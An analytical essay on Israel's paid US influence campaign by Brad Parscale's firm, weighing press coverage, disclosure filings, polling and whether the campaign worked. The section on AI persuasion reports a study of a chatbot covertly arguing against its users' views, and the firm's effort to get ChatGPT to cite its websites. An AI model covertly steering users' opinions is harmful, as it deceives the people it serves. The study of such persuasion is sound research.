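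Ynet's article did not support the headline either. In the opening paragraph, Ynet wrote that the campaign aimed to strengthen Israel's standing among young conservatives and MAGA supporters, and attributed the claim about Iran to American officials. Time's title mentions the MAGA base but not Iran, so the error seems to have begun at Ynet, perhaps because an editor wanted the newest and most dramatic part of the story at the top.

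Other Israeli summaries of Time varied in how cautiously they made the claim. *TIME* (2026), which NEWSru.co.il published in Russian 27 minutes before Ynet's Hebrew article appeared, was among the most careful.

| Outlet and place in the article | Claim about the Iran agreement |
|---|---|
| Ynet, Hebrew headline | Israel hired Parscale to change opinion on it |
| Ynet, summary under the headline | Influencers he recruited also acted against Trump's policy after the signing |
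| Ynet, opening paragraph | American officials said the campaign was eventually also meant to affect debate about Trump's policy |
| Ynetnews, opening paragraphs | American officials feared that the campaign may also have influenced the debate |
| NEWSru.co.il, text | White House officials suspected a network linked to Parscale of spreading criticism |
| The Jerusalem Post, 15 July | Time linked Parscale to a campaign that paid influencers to turn their audiences against the ceasefire |
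| The Jerusalem Post, 19 July | Time reported that Parscale ran a campaign denouncing the ceasefire |

On 17 July the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, took the claim further. He cited Time's article and accused Israel of a campaign to "bamboozle" the American administration into the war, but Time's evidence was about reactions to the ceasefire, nearly four months after the war began.

### Public filings and unsigned texts

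Parscale has answered most criticism by pointing to his filings. "You didn't 'uncover' anything," he told the Examiner in March, saying his firm had already disclosed the websites to the Justice Department. In July he said FARA filings publicly disclosed everything he had "created and did".

This defence has considerable merit. According to the form Clock Tower X (2026) submitted on 31 July, filings are public records that can be inspected in Washington and read online. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of the firm's informational materials had reached number 155 by 13 June. The Examiner criticised the websites but judged that Parscale and Israel had been more open than many foreign agents.

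But a public register helps only people who know what to look for. The department files these documents under the name Clock Tower X, while the first text to Jessica in Alabama came from "John with Friends for Peace" and named neither the firm nor Israel. So Parscale could disclose his work to the government while the people it was meant to persuade did not know who was paying for it. His defence is stronger for the websites and emails, which carry a label naming Israel, than for the texts.

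The register contains only what agents report, so it also can't settle the question about influencers. On 17 July, Alex Bruesewitz, a political adviser to Trump, argued on Megyn Kelly's show for more disclosure of paid political posts on social media.

Even labelled material can take time to reach the register. The Justice Department stamped its copy of the 22 April email about Iran on 29 May, more than five weeks after Clock Tower X sent it. Unless the firm had filed another copy earlier, nobody could have found the email in the public record during the April talks it coincided with.

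## Judging the claim that the campaign failed

Ynet called the campaign a failure the day before the Journal report appeared. The headline of Eichner's Hebrew article of 17 July translates as "Israel's failed influence campaign in the US: 'We paid money, but the situation only got worse'". The English version, published 55 minutes later, had a milder headline about "big budgets" and "growing backlash", with "failed" moved to the line below. This is a third pair of Ynet articles in which the English is softer than the Hebrew.

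Israeli critics meant different things by failure. Some complained of wasted money and others of damage to relations with the Trump administration. Some thought no publicity could make up for unpopular policies, while others wanted more publicity under better leadership. Each complaint has to be judged on its own evidence.

### The official who paid "a lot of money"

The claim that the money was wasted rests largely on one quotation. Eichner's English version attributes it to an unnamed senior official in Israel: "We paid a lot of money, but the situation only kept getting worse." Eichner wrote that the official "was quoted" but did not say by whom.

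The quotation came from Time magazine. According to Ynetnews, which summarised Time's investigation on 14 July, "an Israeli official familiar with the arrangement" told the magazine that officials were "pissed at Brad Parscale". The official said Israel had paid him lots of money. "But what did he do with it? Things have only ..." Ynet's Hebrew summary of the investigation carried a shortened version under its headline the same afternoon. Ynet had therefore already published the quotation when Eichner repeated it, and readers who saw it in both articles had heard from only one official.

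Eichner also described the source differently, as "senior" rather than "familiar with the arrangement", as Time had put it. More importantly, the original quotation was a client's complaint about a contractor. Eichner left out Parscale's name and used the quotation in an article about hundreds of millions of shekels, where it reads like an insider's verdict on Israeli hasbara as a whole. The official may well have been right about Parscale, but anyone involved in hiring him had a reason to blame him rather than the decision to hire him.

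Eytan Gilboa, a professor of international communication at Bar-Ilan University, has argued for two decades that Israel spends too little on public diplomacy. In the JTA article that The Times of Israel ran in the spring, he welcomed the larger 2026 budget and the decision to concentrate it in the Foreign Ministry. "Perhaps $730 million is not enough," he said. But he was also "quite pessimistic" and thought Israel had already lost a generation of Americans. He was talking about the worldwide budget, months before Time's investigation, so his support for more money is not a defence of Parscale's contract.

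Israel's consul general in Los Angeles, Israel Bachar, made a stronger claim in the same article. He said that most of the money so far had gone on social media and delegations, and that everyone who returned from a trip to Israel "understands better and is more supportive". He offered no measurements. People who accept such an invitation may already be friendlier to Israel than most, and the warm things they tell their hosts are a poor guide to what they will think a year later.

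The official also complained early. Parscale's June agreement provided for monthly payments until October, so in mid-July Israel had not yet received much of the work it was paying for.

### Damage in Washington

Eichner's most serious charge was that the campaign had "produced the opposite result" from the one Israel wanted. The evidence was the suspicion inside the Trump administration, above all Vance's public accusation, which Eichner called "an unusual and serious event".

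This charge is easier to support than a claim about public opinion, because it concerns a few officials who said they were angry. It doesn't depend on whether Parscale's influencers attacked the agreement with Iran, since a mistaken suspicion can harm relations as much as a correct one. It is harder to tell how much of the anger the campaign caused. Vance was defending an agreement that had many critics in Israel, and he could have clashed with Israelis over it even if Parscale had never worked for Israel.

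Parscale told the Washington Examiner that there wasn't "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration, and that his goal had always been "to strengthen relationships, not damage them". This defends his intentions, but Eichner's complaint was about the result. If a contractor's work leads the vice president to denounce the client on a popular podcast, that is a problem even if the contractor meant well.

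### Whether publicity can make up for policy

Ilan Manor, a senior lecturer at Ben-Gurion University who studies the Foreign Ministry's online work, disagrees with the common Israeli belief that the country has never told its story well enough. He told JTA that before 7 October 2023 the ministry's accounts reached about a billion people, a scale only the United States could rival. He thinks Israel has the skill and infrastructure it needs. "The problem is that people don't believe the state anymore," he said, and he doesn't think money will fix that.

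Two American scholars in the same article cited earlier US publicity efforts. Nicholas Cull of the University of Southern California pointed out that the United States' Cold War publicity budget peaked during the Vietnam War but did not save the war's reputation. Shibley Telhami of the University of Maryland sat on a US government commission in 2005, when the government was trying to repair the damage of the Iraq War with campaigns aimed at Muslims. He summed up the commission's conclusion as "it's the policy, stupid".

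These comparisons with other countries' wars don't measure Israel's campaign. Telhami also acknowledged that good public diplomacy can help "on the margins", among a small percentage of people. A campaign that won over one recipient in a hundred would be consistent with that view, and whether it was worth the price would depend on who those people were and how long they stayed persuaded.

The campaign may also have made Manor's credibility problem worse, and Parscale's contract may have harmed people who supported Israel without being paid. JTA reported that, as news of paid influencers and front websites spread, pro-Israel posts routinely drew comments accusing the writers of being foreign agents, including writers whom nobody had paid.

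Sa'ar defended the spending during the budget talks in December 2025, saying that Israel should invest in hasbara as it does in "jets, bombs, and missile interceptors", because "this is an existential issue". High stakes can justify an attempt with a poor chance of success, but they don't help a minister choose between text messages, church exhibitions and films. Sa'ar's comparison is awkward because an air force can find out whether an interceptor hits its target before buying more.

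Bachar defended the spending but partly agreed with the critics. He didn't think poor messaging was the main cause of Israel's declining standing in the United States, and blamed "sociological changes in America that have nothing to do with us". If he is right, better messages can't remove the main cause of the decline.

The other main defence is that Israel has to answer its opponents. In March, Parscale told the Washington Examiner that his firm was addressing "demonstrably false claims by Iran". He later told the Journal, according to The Jerusalem Post, that "the existential threat to Israel is misinformation, from any side". Israel's supporters also argue that it has to answer pro-Palestinian groups.

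Iran does run online influence operations in the United States, so Israel has something to respond to. But this defence assumes that Americans' opinion of Israel would have fallen further if nobody had responded. That may be true, though a poll showing a fall can't confirm or refute it.

### Erdan's "army of hasbara"

Gilad Erdan, a former Israeli ambassador to the United Nations, wanted a much bigger effort. In an interview published by The Jerusalem Post on 8 August (*Gilad Erdan*), he said the government had "abandoned" the battle over Israel's image, and called for an "army of hasbara" under its own chief of staff. He said leaders of Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, had told him that Israel was losing young Republicans. He also said he had learned a lot from the methods of Students for Justice in Palestine and other opponents of Israel, and argued that Israel could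 outspend Qatar, whose economy is about a third the size of Israel's.

Two days before the interview appeared, Erdan had launched a right-wing party to run in the coming general election, so he was campaigning against the government he criticised. He recalled his shock at finding, when he arrived at the UN, that he had only $10,000 for public activities in New York, but that was before the large budgets of 2025 and 2026. By August 2026, "few people with little money" did not seem to fit a programme with NIS 2.35 billion. It may still have been true of the embassy and the eight consulates, if most of the new money went to advertising platforms, delegations and contractors.

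Joanna Landau, who founded the branding non-profit Vibe Israel, made a better version of the argument months earlier. According to JTA, she called the 2026 budget "a long overdue course correction", but warned that nobody was in charge of Israel's overall message and that most of the money would be spent on the same tools as before. "A large budget poured into a broken system produces scale, not strategy," she wrote. The Foreign Ministry officials who complained to Eichner of being bypassed would probably have agreed with her.

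By summer 2026, the government had begun to fix the leadership problem by appointing Gilon and Hotovely, so the complaint about it is much stronger for 2025.

Erdan's view is hard to reconcile with Manor's, because if Americans no longer believe the Israeli state, more official spokespeople will reach more people who don't believe it.

### The figures from Pew

Most of the Israeli criticism relies on a long-running survey question about Israel as a country. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of Israel, Netanyahu have turned more negative* reports that the share of American adults with an unfavourable opinion rose from 53% in spring 2025 to 60% in March 2026, while the favourable share fell from 45% to 37%. The 2026 survey covered 3,507 people, and the change is too large to attribute to sampling error.

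Jewish Insider's *Israel at new low in favorability* (2026) reported the same poll but gave different figures for 2025, 42% favourable and 55% unfavourable. Both would give a change of five points, not the "seven-point drop" in the article's own text, so Pew's table is the one to use.

The Jerusalem Post's figures of 69% for the Israeli government and 42% for the Israeli people don't belong to this series. They come from a Pew survey of 12,574 adults, carried out from 4 to 17 May and published on 9 July (Pew Research Center, *Americans’ views of Israelis have grown increasingly negative*, 2026). The unfavourable share for Israel itself was also 42% in 2022, so anyone who confused the two questions could conclude that opinion of the country had recovered to its 2022 level.

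Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of the Israeli people, government have grown more negative* gives a separate series of figures on Americans' views of the Israeli people. Pew's *Wide partisan gaps exist in Americans’ views of Israeli and Palestinian people* divides the favourable answers by party, counting people who lean towards a party as its supporters.

| Share of US adults | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
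|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable view of Israel | 42% | – | 53% | 60% |
| Unfavourable view of the Israeli people | 25% | 28% | 38% | 42% |
| Favourable view of the Israeli people, Republicans | 77% | 76% | 67% | 65% |
| Favourable view of the Israeli people, Democrats | 62% | 58% | 48% | 43% |

### Why the fall can't show what the campaign did

The dates alone make Pew's seven-point rise a weak test of Parscale's work. Clock Tower X registered in September 2025 and the texts began in November, so about half of the year between the two surveys had passed before the firm started. The March survey also could not have measured the work covered by the seven monthly payments that began in April, which make up about two-thirds of the $46.5 million. Unfavourable views had already risen by 11 points between 2022 and 2025, before Israel hired the firm.

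The wars are a bigger obstacle to judging the campaign. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in late February, and Pew polled Americans about Israel a month later. Jewish Insider attributed the result to the Iran war. That is a reasonable guess, but the war can't be the whole explanation. All Israel News reported that a Gallup survey in February had already found, for the first time, that more Americans sympathised with the Palestinians than with Israel.

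Pew found that 60% of Americans viewed Israel unfavourably, but judging the campaign requires knowing what that share would have been with the same wars and no campaign. If it would have been 62%, the campaign lowered it by two points, but if it would have been 59%, the campaign raised it by one.

Calcalist's CTech cited the 60% figure as the reason for the campaign, writing that Israel had committed tens of millions of dollars "in response" to its worsening image. Governments tend to buy publicity when their reputation is falling, so spending and unpopularity would rise together even if the publicity helped a little.

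Defenders of the campaign could misuse the polls as easily as its critics. Unfavourable views of the Israeli people rose by ten points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, but by only four between 2025 and 2026, when the campaign was under way. That slowdown doesn't show that the texts worked, because such a fast rise may have been bound to slow anyway and the surveys weren't necessarily a year apart.

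Comparing the parties looks more promising, because Parscale aimed mainly at conservatives, but it is still not a fair test. Between 2025 and 2026, favourable views of the Israeli people fell by two points among Republicans and by five among Democrats. The campaign may not explain that difference, because Republicans follow different news from Democrats and their own president was fighting alongside Israel. Pew's figures also don't separate the people who received a text from those who didn't. In March, 57% of Republicans under 50, the age group that mattered most to the campaign, had an unfavourable view of Israel.

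### What an experiment would have needed

The Journal called the campaign an experiment, but a scientific experiment needs several things that none of the coverage mentioned. It needs a comparison group of similar people who don't get the messages. Researchers have to assign people to the groups at random, because otherwise the groups may differ from the start. They also have to choose the outcome they will measure before they see any results.

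The text messages would have suited this design well. Sparkfire could have texted a randomly chosen half of a list of phone numbers. Some weeks later, a polling company with no visible connection to Friends for Peace could have asked everyone on the list the same question about Israel. Apart from chance, any difference between the two halves' answers would be the effect of the texts.

The poll would have to include people who ignored the texts. People who reply to a stranger's text about Israel are probably more interested in the subject than most, and may have firmer opinions. Beth Surdut replied and came away suspicious, whereas someone already friendly to Israel might have enjoyed the conversation. If Sparkfire looked only at people who had long conversations, it would learn more about who likes such conversations than about whether they change people's opinions.

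Choosing the measure of success beforehand matters because the firm was collecting so much data. With enough questions, states and age groups to choose from, an analyst will almost always find some group that became friendlier to Israel, and presenting that group alone would make the campaign look successful.

With unfavourable opinion near 60%, a researcher using the usual statistical standards would need about 1,500 answers from each half to detect a difference of five points, and about 38,000 from each to detect a difference of one point. Few polls are that large, but Ynet reported that the campaign had sent millions of texts, so the list of phone numbers was probably long enough for at least the five-point test.

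No outlet reported a test of this kind. Shayovich came closest on the Israeli side when he wrote on LinkedIn that "successful" pilots had led to a bigger budget, but he is not known to have explained what counted as success. The first American contract listed "sentiment movement" as a measure, and Clock Tower X paid Portman Road Strategies for polling among other services. The firm may therefore have surveys from before and after some of its work. Even those would have the same weakness as Pew's figures unless they included a comparison group.

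### Fifty million impressions

The clearest target in Parscale's first contract was at least 50 million impressions a month, as Axios reported in September 2025. An impression is one appearance of an ad or post on somebody's screen, and many people will have scrolled past it. Fifty million impressions could come from 50 million people seeing one video each, or from a million people seeing 50 each.

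Impressions, the 100 pieces of content a month and the number of texts sent all measure output. A client needs such figures to check that a contractor has done the work. If the $1.5 million monthly fee had paid only for 50 million impressions, each would have cost three cents, but that figure doesn't measure the cost of changing a viewer's mind.

Clock Tower X could have met every one of these targets without improving anyone's opinion of Israel. A few good conversations could also persuade people while adding little to the monthly total. If ChatGPT cites Allyvia, one of the websites, the firm has reached one of its goals even if nobody reads the answer or believes it.

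The Israeli official's remark and Parscale's contract were about different things, so Parscale could have delivered what he promised even if Israel was less popular than before.

### Evidence from other AI persuasion

The closest outside evidence is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary), or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single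 open conversation shifted them by 0.36, or 21 points. The texts from Friends for Peace don't match either condition. They hid who was paying but were openly about Israel, they came from strangers rather than from a chatbot people were already using, and they concerned a country at war rather than economic policy. Recipients could also ignore them. If a full conversation moved people by 21 points, and two recipients in a hundred had one, the average effect across everyone texted would be about 0.4 points.

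The covert chatbot is a closer match for Clock Tower X's websites, and its results aren't encouraging for the firm. The chatbot achieved very little even though the researchers controlled everything it wrote, while Parscale's team could only put pages online and hope that ChatGPT would use them.

Tadepalli (2026) finds the same gap between studies and ordinary life in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI systems moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, but Tadepalli argues that nobody has shown comparable effects outside such studies. Study participants have already agreed to talk, and getting that agreement may be the hardest part of Sparkfire's job.

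Unwanted persuasion may also put people off. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), an experiment in the United States and Britain, found that people considered political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when it tried to persuade them. The Friends for Peace senders first asked for people's views, which may have delayed that reaction until recipients guessed the purpose. Surdut's suspicion fits this explanation, but one annoyed recipient can't show how common the reaction was.

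### The debate from August to October

After July, Israeli critics wrote less about Parscale and more about who should run hasbara. An exception was Wullman's August article in Ynet on the fake research institute. Its Hebrew headline said that the effort to influence ChatGPT had failed. That claim was narrower than Eichner's and easier to check, because anyone can repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and count the sources it cites. But those counts don't show whether the answers changed readers' minds.

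On 15 September, Ynet published Nina Fox's *לא כ"כ אגבי למרות הכול* (2026) ("Not so collateral after all"), whose headline adds that Israel had lost the battle over consciousness. A separate uproar over "Naza", the Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, prompted the article. Fox blamed disorganisation. The government had opened a hasbara ministry in early 2023 and closed it within months, then left the national directorate without a head for about two years. Officials often replied to accusations only after the foreign press had settled on its version of events.

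Fox's complaint resembles Erdan's, without the election campaign. Fox also gives the government some credit for belated improvements, since ministers approved Hotovely's appointment in April and Doron Spielman took up the new post of directorate spokesman in July. Slow replies are a plausible reason for losing arguments in the news, but Parscale's failure was different, because his firm was producing material all the time.

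The October critics disagreed more with each other. Porath treated the spending on AI platforms as a sign of weakness, while Teller accepted the need for hasbara and worried mainly about who would be accountable for it.
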